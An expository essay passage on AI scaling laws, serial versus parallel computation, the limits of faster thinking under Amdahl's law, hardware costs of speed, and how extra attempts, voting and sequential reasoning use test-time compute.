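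The valley method is also biased, because it fits a symmetrical parabola to a lopsided valley and researchers often sample the valley off-centre. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to published data from Llama 3, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. It overestimated the best amount of text by about 60%, so the best model for that budget would have been about 1.6 times as large as the one the method picked. But the error wasted only 6.5% of the computation, because loss changes slowly near the bottom of the valley.

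Scaling laws may predict the next model well, but long extrapolations are much less certain. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for the most extreme curves that fitted each set at least as well as the standard one. When extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in how much computation a given loss would require.

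Results from small networks can also mislead. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found scaling laws in networks with as few as 4 million parameters, but they needed to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to fit the laws accurately. When they tried only four, they saw no law. Larger networks were easier to train well, as the share of settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. In a careless comparison, some of the larger networks' apparent advantage may therefore come from poor tuning of the smaller ones.

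### Where the exponents might come from

Researchers disagree on why loss follows a power law. The usual explanation is that language itself contains one. Suppose predicting text takes many separate skills, and the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a). A network with room for n skills learns the n most common, and the frequencies of the rest add up to roughly a constant times 1/n^a. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, the size term falls as N^−a. The exponent would then depend on the text, and could differ between languages or subjects.

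Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from how the networks work, and divide the reducible loss into three parts:

- **Width** is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. The network has to represent far more features than that, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. The resulting loss is proportional to 1/width.
- **Depth** is the number of layers. Layers seem to make similar small corrections, and their errors partly cancel out. This part of the loss is proportional to 1/depth.
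- **Training time** matters because the network learns more slowly as its predictions sharpen. The function that turns its outputs into probabilities, called softmax, produces weaker and weaker corrections. This part falls with the one-third power of training time.

The number of parameters, N, is about 12 × width² × depth. If a network keeps its proportions as it grows, width and depth both rise with the cube root of N, so the size term falls as N^(−1/3). The amount of text, D, is roughly proportional to training time, so the data term falls as D^(−1/3). The best use of computation increases both N and D in proportion to its square root, so the reducible loss falls as computation to the power −1/6. Halving that loss takes 64 times as much computation, compared with about 49 times under Besiroglu's constants.

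When Liu and Gore let the exponents vary on Hoffmann's data, they got 0.87 for width, 0.97 for depth and 0.34 for data. These are near the predicted values of 1, 1 and 1/3, though the width exponent is about two standard errors below the prediction. They present the idea as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, better data and ordinary design changes affect only the coefficients. Even so, a 10% cut in the coefficient on computation would have about the same effect as 88% more computation. A network with different built-in assumptions might have different exponents as well.

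Evidence from image classifiers fits less well with universal exponents. A network's weights tend to grow during training, and D'Amico, Bocchi and Negri (2025) found in *Implicit Bias Produces Neural Scaling Laws in Learning Curves* that error at first falls as a power of the weights' size. They also found that the best size is a power of the amount of data. Together, these relations produce the familiar scaling law for data, but the exponents depended on details such as the training algorithm.

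More parameters cannot make up for information that is missing from the data. In *Meta-Scaling Laws*, Han, Saria and colleagues (2026) found that reversible changes to text, images and speech left the scaling exponents almost unchanged. Irreversible changes, such as rounding that merges different inputs, raised the loss that remains no matter how much data the network gets.

### From loss to capability

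Besiroglu's formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and about 1.97 for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla scored over seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. A small difference in average loss can accompany a large difference on a particular test, because most of the text in the average has little to do with that test.

Sometimes the scoring turns steady improvement into a jump. If a task has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, raising the accuracy of each step from 80% to 90% and then 95% raises the success rate from 11% to 35% and then 60%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an extreme case in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale, but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. The result jumps from 0 to 1 although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. According to *Why are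 LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly in large models, come from measures like this.

All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored models on two exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. Scores still began to improve markedly only once the loss fell below a certain level. Sometimes the all-or-nothing result is also the one that matters, such as whether a program runs.

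A smooth fall in loss does not always produce a smooth gain on a task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found predictable improvement in 18. On the others, results jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Details of the experiment could change the pattern. For example, one test of common-sense questions produced a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another.

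Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. The 2026 work on small-scale experiments relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. But *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that kept improving at mathematics and coding long after its loss had levelled off, which suggests that loss doesn't capture every gain in capability.

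Composite indices do not depend on any one test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach. The index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, using item-response theory, a method from educational testing. In the standard form of this method, a model's chance of success depends on its ability minus the difficulty of the question, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The composite can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks jump, because the jumps come at different levels of ability.

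### What size alone still adds

Larger networks still have lower loss when other things are equal. In 404 recent training runs that Liu and Gore analysed, the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with the 0.30 power of the number of parameters, so a tenfold increase in size halved it. Increasing size does not reduce the part that depends on the amount of data, so adding parameters without adding text soon brings little improvement. Czech and colleagues report that developers still often train their largest models near the best ratio of text to parameters. They usually train smaller models on far more text than that, which costs more in training but produces a model that is cheaper to run.

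A small model can therefore match an older, larger one even if size still matters. Chinchilla outperformed GPT-3, a model two years older with two and a half times as many parameters, largely because it was trained on more text. Besiroglu's constants suggest that a network with 20 billion parameters would need about 3.1 trillion tokens to match Gopher's predicted loss. One with 10 billion would need about 40 trillion, and one with fewer than about 7 billion could never match it on the same kind of text.

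In practice, small models can beat those limits with better data or training methods. The survey of emergent abilities compares two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, and reports that abilities appeared earlier in models trained on higher-quality data. A small model can also make up some of the difference by computing for longer on each question.

Sparse models can gain parameters without a matching rise in the computation per token, whereas in ordinary networks the two grow together. The best-known kind, the mixture-of-experts model, does this by sending each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Hoffmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding experts helped less as models grew, but they warn that the study used a fixed amount of text and may have understated the benefit. Liu and Gore predict that sparse models will have the same scaling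 exponents as ordinary ones but different coefficients. They have not tested this prediction.

Czech and colleagues examined a published fit for a sparse model that handles several kinds of media, which suggests that it can be best to spend more than half of the extra budget on size. The fit's data exponent was about 1.9 times its parameter exponent, so its size term falls more slowly than its data term and more resources must go to size to compensate. The best number of parameters then rises with about the 0.66 power of computation, compared with 0.5 under Hoffmann's rule.

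### Linear gains from exponential resources

A common claim is that capability grows linearly only if resources grow exponentially. Yudkowsky used the growth of hominid brains to argue against models of this kind. For artificial networks, whether the claim holds depends on the scale used to measure capability.

Under Besiroglu's constants, each tenfold increase in training computation removes about a third of the reducible loss, provided that size and data grow together. The loss itself therefore falls by less each time. Starting from the network with 1 billion parameters, the first tenfold increase lowers it by 0.24 and the second by 0.16. The claim that each tenfold increase brings the same gain is exactly right for the logarithm of the reducible loss. It fails on a test with a sharp threshold, where one tenfold increase may bring no improvement and the next nearly all of it.

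The claim looks roughly right on a composite index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that estimated capability has risen linearly over time, while developers have increased their computation exponentially. But developers also improved their data and methods over the same years, so the trend doesn't show how much size or computation contributed. The index is also logarithmic, because each equal step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so a steady rise on it can mean accelerating gains on another scale.

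The length of the jobs a model can finish is one such scale. Suppose any mistake ruins a job, and the error rate per step is small and falls in proportion to the reducible loss. Each tenfold increase in computation then lets the model finish jobs about 50% longer with the same chance of success. A model that could manage 100 steps would go to about 150 and then to about 225, so each increase adds more steps than the one before.

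## What faster thinking can and cannot do

Raising a mind's clock speed lets it reach the same answers sooner and carry out more steps in sequence before a deadline. Finishing a translation in one minute instead of ten does not make the translation better. But if a problem needs a long chain of reasoning and the deadline is an hour away, a mind running ten times as fast can follow a chain ten times as long and may find an answer the slower mind would have missed.

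With unlimited time and memory, a slower mind would eventually reach the same results as a faster one. But a researcher has perhaps forty working years, so no one person could finish a proof that takes five hundred years of thought at human speed. A mind a hundred times as fast would need five years.

### A hundred steps a second

Neurons can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second, such as recognising a face, can involve at most about a hundred steps in a row. Yudkowsky takes this "hundred-step rule" from a 1982 paper by Feldman and Ballard. The visual cortex may perform billions of operations in that second, but only because billions of neurons work at once.

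Computers can carry out far longer chains of steps. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary processor from 2013 could perform about 10^14 steps in sequence in a day. A human conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, would contain only about 10^12 remarks.

These steps aren't equivalent, though. A processor's step may only add or multiply two numbers, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of others. Garry Kasparov played competitive chess against Deep Blue with a brain limited to a hundred serial steps a second. In three minutes of thought about a move, he had time for about 18,000 steps, but vast numbers of neurons contributed to each one.

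Language models fall somewhere between the two. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which must run one after another to produce each token, so one pass is about as deep as one second of human thought. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, lists an output speed of about 62 tokens a second for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. At that speed, a model with GPT-3's 96 layers would run through about 6,000 layers in sequence each second.

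### Problems that have to be solved in order

Extra serial steps help most on problems that can't be divided among several people. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku, the puzzle in which each row, column and block must contain every number from 1 to 9. In an easy puzzle, the printed numbers directly determine many of the blanks, so several people could fill them in at the same time. In a hard puzzle, most blanks depend on other blanks. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra helpers speed up only the easy ones.

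Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, makes this more precise by describing how the number of sequential steps grows with the size of the problem. One person adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions in a row. 500,000 helpers can add the numbers in pairs in the first round, add the results in pairs in the second, and reach the total in the twentieth. Doubling both the length of the list and the number of helpers adds only one round.

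For an input of size N, Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it within two limits:

width ≤ N^a and depth ≤ (log N)^b

Here a and b are fixed numbers. The width is how many gates work at once, and the depth is how many must work one after another. They call any problem outside this class inherently serial. Their argument assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial.

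A simple system called Rule 110 shows why they believe it. It starts with a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and produces new rows one at a time. A cell becomes 0 if it and its two neighbours were all 0, if all three were 1, or if only the left neighbour was 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. Starting from a single 1 among zeros, the first six rows are 1, 11, 111, 1101, 11111 and 110001, leaving out the surrounding zeros.

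In the cellular automaton Rule 110, a computer with enough processors can update every cell in a row at once, so a long row takes no more time than a short one. But finding the value of a cell in the millionth row seems to require working through the rows before it. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if given a suitable starting row, so a general way to skip most of its rows would also be a way to skip most of the steps in every efficient computation.

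A wide enough machine could skip the steps by storing the answer for every possible starting row, but for a row of 300 cells, that table would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. More generally, a shallow network can often imitate a deep one only if it is exponentially wider. Liu and colleagues therefore criticise scaling research, including the work of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams, for reporting computation as a single total, as if width and depth were interchangeable.

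They argue that many practical problems are serial too, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical questions. Colliding billiard balls can imitate any computer, so predicting exactly where they will end up can be as hard as predicting Rule 110. If a model loses track of a ball that rolls out of view in a video, it can only locate the ball by working through every collision since the ball was last visible.

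Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has limits. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and much easier to compute in parallel. For example, predicting the pressure of a gas doesn't require calculating the path of each molecule. On still harder problems, the main difficulty is the huge number of possibilities to search rather than the length of any one chain of steps. Sudoku on ever larger grids is thought to be one of these problems. Helpers can divide the search by trying different guesses, so Sudoku is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for the theory.

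### How a language model gains depth

The transformer, the network design behind most large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so in a single pass it performs the same number of sequential steps on a hard question as on an easy one. Earlier researchers proved that such a network, with limited numerical precision and a reasonable width, can solve only problems whose required depth does not grow with the size of the input. If Rule 110 is as serial as it appears, no transformer can predict row N from every starting row in a single pass once N is large enough.

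Writing out its reasoning gives the model more depth, because each pass adds a token to the text that the next pass can use. A model with 96 layers that writes 1,000 tokens before answering can go through up to 96,000 layers in sequence. On Rule 110, it could write out each row and use it to work out the next. But only the token carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so the model gets the extra depth only if it writes down useful intermediate results.

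Repetition alone doesn't guarantee more depth. Diffusion models start from random noise and refine their output over many steps. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a diffusion model built on a network of constant depth can't solve inherently serial problems, even with infinitely many steps. They also cite a study of text generation in which the results from 1,024 steps were similar to those from 32.

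Depth also seems to matter in practice. In experiments on controlling a simulated humanoid body, Liu and colleagues report that a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units. The wider network may still be able to represent a good solution, but one that is harder to reach through training. Comparing one long attempt with many short ones on the same budget tests the value of serial reasoning more directly.

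### Quick reactions and slow solutions

For more than a century, studies have found that people who react faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. But *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner et al., 2023) found that participants with higher intelligence scores were faster only on simple tests. On hard problems, which had no time limit and required several seconds or minutes, they took longer than others to reach correct solutions.

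The team also simulated each participant's brain, combining the measured connections between its regions with a general model of how neurons make decisions and hold information in working memory. The simulations reproduced the link between speed and performance and suggested that the brain trades speed for accuracy.

This fits the distinction between clock speed and serial depth, because the time someone takes on a hard problem depends on both how many steps they take and how fast each one is. A person who settles for the first plausible answer finishes early. The finding doesn't imply that slower neurons are better. The older correlations don't show that faster neurons make people cleverer either, because attention and efficient use of steps also affect reaction times. Nobody has a brain that runs ten times as fast as another person's, so none of this evidence shows what a tenfold increase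 in speed would do.

### When a fast mind has to wait

A common objection to expecting much from faster thinking is that most work involves more than thinking. Scientists wait for experiments and instruments, and everyone waits for other people. If a faster mind has to wait just as long, the waiting limits how much time it can save.

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe the limits of parallel computing, gives the size of that ceiling. Suppose that thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by

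1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For example, a 100-day project might consist of 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting:

| Speed of thinking | Length of project | Overall speed-up | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 days | 1× | 20% |
| 2× | 60 days | 1.7× | 33% |
| 10× | 28 days | 3.6× | 71% |
| 100× | 20.8 days | 4.8× | 96% |
| Unlimited | 20 days | 5× | 100% |

The project can never finish more than five times as quickly, however fast the thinking becomes. The same formula applies to adding processors instead of making them faster, but then the part that doesn't speed up is the serial steps of the calculation.

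A similar effect appears in a commercial AI service. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a mode that runs the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol up to 14 times as fast as standard. But *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), from Cerebras, which makes the chips behind the service, reports that a set of realistic office tasks finished only 5.6 times as fast. If the model wrote 14 times as fast throughout those tests, Amdahl's law implies that operations other than writing had taken about 12% of the original time. Even instant writing would then make the tasks less than nine times as fast.

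Yudkowsky accepts that some sciences would gain little from speed alone. Particle physicists depend on expensive accelerators, and astronomers who thought twice as fast might still have to wait for a telescope. Theoretical mathematics is at the other extreme, since thinking is nearly its only limit. He believes that most research is closer to mathematics. Telescopes and accelerators run on tight schedules around the clock, but many laboratories shut down at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers' time is scarcer than the equipment's.

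That is fair evidence about where the bottleneck is now, although experiments can still be running in a dark laboratory. OpenAI reports that its researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and read the results the next morning. We also can't tell from this argument how far thinking could speed up before equipment became the bottleneck. In the 100-day project, thinking initially took four times as long as waiting, but once thinking was ten times faster, waiting took longer.

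Yudkowsky next replies that people would then invest in faster equipment. Nobody has had much reason to build a robotic arm that works a thousand times as fast as a human can direct it, but better instruments would be worth much more once thought became fast and cheap. The economic argument is sound, but he concedes that building new instruments takes longer than rewriting an algorithm, so it could still delay a rapid chain of improvements. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a 72-hour wait for a protein from a laboratory would feel like about 8,200 years.

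He also argues that a fast mind could use the waiting time to get more out of existing data. He pictures a civilisation in a box with a slow internet connection, planning the quickest route to better tools. His main example was predicting the shapes of proteins. He expected that if thinking alone could solve that problem, machines built from molecules would follow very soon.

Events since 2013 support only half of this. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods, after training on structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. The existing data did contain far more than people had extracted from it. But solving the problem Yudkowsky named has not been enough to produce the molecular machines, and designers of new proteins still have to make and test them. This doesn't refute him, because he was writing about a mind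 far cleverer than any human, which might need fewer tests.

Waiting for other people is harder to avoid through investment. Yudkowsky estimates that governments and large bureaucracies take weeks or months to react. A fast AI would have to wait for them if it needed a permit, but otherwise it could act many times before they responded.

Yudkowsky himself doubts that faster hardware will be a key factor in AI's improvement. He expects bigger gains from better algorithms, including ones that need fewer serial steps per thought, and from spreading a system across more existing machines. When he wrote in 2013, single processors had barely become faster at running steps in sequence since 2004.

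### Why chips supply width more cheaply than speed

Yudkowsky nevertheless made a strong argument for serial computing. A fast processor can do the work of many slow ones, but many slow processors can't always do the work of a fast one. He concluded from this that a skilled designer could build general intelligence with fewer total operations per second if the hardware could run a billion of them in sequence each second, instead of only a hundred.

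Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, disputes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. A modern processor contains almost 100 billion transistors, and a chip that did one thing at a time would leave nearly all of them unused. In one tick of its clock, the processor could carry out either one operation of a serial program or tens of thousands of the simple multiplications that neural networks need. Yudkowsky and Cannell can both be right, because Yudkowsky's claim is about how useful a serial operation is and Cannell's is about how much hardware it takes. A serial operation is at least as useful as a parallel one, but if it takes thousands of times as much hardware, a developer will use it only for work that cannot be done in parallel.

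Moving data limits the speed of language models even more tightly. To write each token, a chip must move the network's parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Cannell gives round figures for a high-end graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models: 100 gigabytes of memory, 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, and only about 10^12 memory operations a second.

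Suppose such a chip runs a network with 50 billion parameters, each taking up one byte, and reads one parameter per memory operation. Reading them all takes 0.05 seconds, so the chip can write at most 20 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter, takes only 0.0001 seconds, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle 99.8% of the time.

Operators avoid this waste by batching, or processing many users' requests together. The chip can then use each parameter it fetches for every request in the batch. On these figures, it could write 500 separate texts at 20 tokens a second each in about the time it would take to write one. Real batches are often smaller, because each request also needs memory of its own. Even so, batching lets a company offer hundreds of copies of a model far more cheaply than one copy running hundreds of times as fast.

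Splitting a network among several chips makes it faster, because each chip reads only its own share of the parameters. However, the chips must exchange results as the calculation moves through the layers, and these exchanges take up more of the total time as each chip's share shrinks.

Cannell applies the same reasoning to a network as large as a human brain, which he estimates would need about 10 terabytes of memory. A hundred GPUs would have just enough memory to hold it. They would take a tenth of a second to read the whole network, so they could complete about ten full passes a second, while neurons can fire about a hundred times a second. Cannell has argued that a computer able to run one such mind at human speed could also run about a thousand instances of it, and that buying a thousand times as many chips would add instances rather than speed.

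This argument depends heavily on the hardware and the kind of network. A sparse model needs to read only some of its parameters for each token, and some chips can read memory faster than others. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the chip. It spreads a model's layers over a series of wafers so that the parameters stay in place. Cerebras reports that Artificial Analysis measured its service running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times as fast as the fastest service using GPUs.

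Such speed takes a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters would fill 23 of these wafers. Cannell expects that only chips that do arithmetic where they store the data will match the brain's size and run much faster, and the Cerebras design is a step toward such chips. Liu and colleagues also want more investment in such hardware, because they expect deeply serial problems to make up a larger share of what people want AI to solve.

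### What faster service costs

AI companies now sell speed separately from capability. Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* describes a service that runs the same model up to 2.5 times as fast with no change in capability. It mainly speeds up the writing of the answer, rather than the wait before the first token. A model can process the words of a question in parallel, but has to write its answer in order.

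The premium for this service has fallen. Willison (2026) noted in *7th February 2026* that a 2.5-fold speed-up of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times the normal price. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that newer and more capable model could run at up to 2.5 times its normal speed for twice its normal price, or $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. These prices are for different models, and a company may set prices to attract customers or ration scarce chips, so they don't directly show what speed costs to supply.

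For the same total cost, a customer can buy either one fast run of Fable 5.2 for an hour or five ordinary runs for an hour. The five ordinary runs together produce twice as much text, but the fast run can build a single chain of reasoning 2.5 times as long as any one of them can. The ordinary runs are the better purchase if the work divides easily.

Larger increases in speed were still hard to buy in August 2026. OpenAI's Ultrafast service could write up to 750 tokens a second, but only selected customers could use it, and the announcement did not include a price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* offered other customers up to 2.5 times the standard speed on the same model. OpenAI's researchers reported that Ultrafast let them run several rounds of experiments in a working day instead of one overnight. How much this speeds up AI research as a whole depends on how long the experiments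 take.

Output speed is also a poor guide to a model's capability. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* reports that Haiku, a smaller and older model, writes 109 tokens a second, while Fable 5.1 writes 65. Yet Haiku scored 17 on the company's index of general ability, and Fable scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Celeris* reports that an even faster model, Celeris-1, wrote 1,521 tokens a second and scored only 6. These models also differ in design and training, so the scores don't mean that speed makes a model worse, but they do show that writing tokens faster doesn't make up for weaker thinking behind each token.

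## A bigger model, a longer attempt or more attempts on the same budget

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can train a larger model, let a model think for longer about each question, or run it several times and keep one of the answers. A fair comparison gives each option the same amount of computation. Board games suit this comparison because the Elo scale measures every player's skill with a single number. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% against it, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%.

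### Training against search in board games

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. Jones used the AlphaZero method, which combines a network with a search program. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. The search explores how the game might continue after those moves, and so finds better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns from games that the combined system plays against itself. After training, the system can search more or fewer positions before each move, which changes its test-time compute.

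Jones trained networks to play Hex, varying the size of the network, the length of training and the size of the board. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of their games. The odds are the same in a much simpler contest, where each player gets random draws in proportion to its computation and the highest number wins. Hex players may behave as if each had a pool of strategies that grows with computation, but Jones treats the matching odds as a coincidence until someone finds them in other games.

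Jones then let players on a 9×9 board search between 1 and 512 positions per move. A player with ten times the training computation needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well. The extra training computation went into both larger networks and longer training, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size. Jones had thought of search as needing much less computation than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. This is probably because search has to improve only one decision, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

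Training happens only once, however, while search uses computation on every move. Multiplying the training computation by ten adds nine times the original amount and cuts the search computation by fourteen-fifteenths. It therefore reduces the total only if the original player would have used at least 9.6 times as much computation on search, over all its games, as on training.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) reports similar gains from computation in the games Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength also followed a scaling law for network size, so a developer could predict which size would give the strongest player for a given training budget.

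### Twice the time or twice the processors

Chess programs allow a more direct test of speed against numbers. *Stockfish 8*, a computer-chess forum post by fastgm, reports 3,000 games that the program Stockfish 8 played against itself. One side ran a single thread (one stream of instructions on a processor) with five minutes per game plus three seconds per move. The other ran two threads for half as long, so both used the same total processor time. The single thread scored 51.0%, a lead of 6 Elo points. Against four threads with a quarter of the time, it scored 52.6%, a lead of 18 points.

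Doubling the thinking time is worth about 90 points in games like these. Another forum member used this to calculate that two threads were as good as one thread running 1.91 times as fast, and four threads as good as one running 3.52 times as fast. Both figures fit Amdahl's law if 95.5% of the work can be divided among threads, which would limit the speed-up from any number of threads to about 22 times. In a different test, quoted in *SMP SF Formula*, eight threads added 179 points and eight times the time added 218. By the same calculation, the eight threads were worth a speed-up of about 5.5 times. A post in *6 cores vs 1 core surprised me* (2024) reports that in more recent data from another program, Torch, doubling the cores was almost as good as doubling the time.

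These results support Yudkowsky's view that speed is worth more than numbers, but the difference is small for the first few processors. The threads also work on the same position and share what they find through a common table, so they are closer to a team than to independent copies. The single thread looked 28.6 half-moves ahead on average and the four threads only 26.3, which suggests that the extra threads helped by widening the search. Some of the loss may also come from hardware, since a processor can slow down when all its cores are busy. *Useful data*, a copy of Stockfish's documentation, describes tests that avoid this by giving each side a fixed number of positions to examine instead of a fixed time.

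### What repeated attempts add

The simplest way to use more computation on a question is to run several copies of a model. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. The chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

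Extra attempts help much less when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose half the problems have a 4% chance of being solved per attempt and the other half have no chance. The average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem solve only 49% of them, and no number of attempts can solve more than half.

Real problems are spread more evenly between easy and nearly impossible. After k attempts, the unsolved ones are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^a, the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/k^a, which is a power law. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, describe the spread with a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1 that behaves in this way near zero. They cite earlier work in which it fitted the results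 of language models. With an average of 2% and a set at 0.3 for illustration, the formula gives:

| Attempts per problem | Solved if every problem has a 2% chance | Solved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 15% |
| 100 | 87% | 46% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 72% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% |

In the last column, each tenfold increase beyond 100 attempts roughly halves the share of unsolved problems. The first attempts solve the easy problems, and later ones are mostly wasted on problems that are already solved or far too hard.

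### Picking out the right answer

These figures measure coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt gets right. A user usually needs one answer, so final accuracy is coverage multiplied by the chance of choosing a right answer when the attempts include one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured both factors with five inexpensive models. Each model wrote three programs for each of 100 programming problems, and at least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases. When the models chose among their own three programs, they submitted a right one in only 376 cases, fewer than the 419 they got right with a single attempt. They often returned no choice, and keeping the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. Choosing the program that passed the most examples published with the problem raised it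 to 453 and cost less than asking the model to judge.

If a test sometimes accepts wrong answers, allowing more attempts doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be right. Suppose each attempt is right with probability p, and the test accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the test accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f). When p is 2% and f is 1%, this is only 67%.

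In mathematics there are often no examples to run, so developers commonly take a majority vote, choosing the answer that appears most often across the attempts. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, the right one is the most frequent after a few attempts. But if it gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding attempts lowers the accuracy of the vote from 30% towards zero.

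In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave four models up to 128 attempts at each question. Most questions reached their best accuracy after a few attempts, but a minority kept improving, which raised the number of attempts needed for the best overall score. In 78 of 84 combinations of model, test and method of choosing an answer, questions needed on average less than half the number of attempts that gave the best score on the whole test.

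*PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which adding more attempts to a vote stopped helping. A single attempt by the 8-billion-parameter starting model solved 75.4% of the problems from the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. A vote among 16 attempts solved 85.9%, but a vote among 256 solved only 84.7%. On Apex, a much harder set of problems, a single attempt scored zero and voting never scored more than 0.3%.

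### One long attempt or many short ones

A model can build on what it has already written instead of starting again each time. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two approaches under the same token limit. In the parallel version, a model made three, six or nine independent attempts, and a vote among them decided the answer. In the sequential version, it made the same number of attempts in a row, each able to use and correct the earlier ones. They tested five open models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, and on a set of graduate-level science questions.

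The sequential version won 43 of the 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where six sequential attempts by Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% and six separate ones scored 30.0%. The sequential version also ended with a vote among its answers. Giving more weight to later answers worked better than giving more weight to early ones, which suggests that the answers were improving.

But each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, which is very short for such problems. Hu and colleagues' starting model used about 50,000 tokens per problem on the 2025 AIME. A separate attempt that ran out of room was probably wasted, while a sequential one could continue where the last had stopped. The gaps fit this explanation, since they averaged about 19 points on the AIME but less than 5 on the science questions. The results for the two GPT-OSS models are also unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B's sequential score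 with six attempts on the 2024 AIME is 66.7% in one of the paper's tables, but at most 56.7% in another, which is no better than its parallel score.

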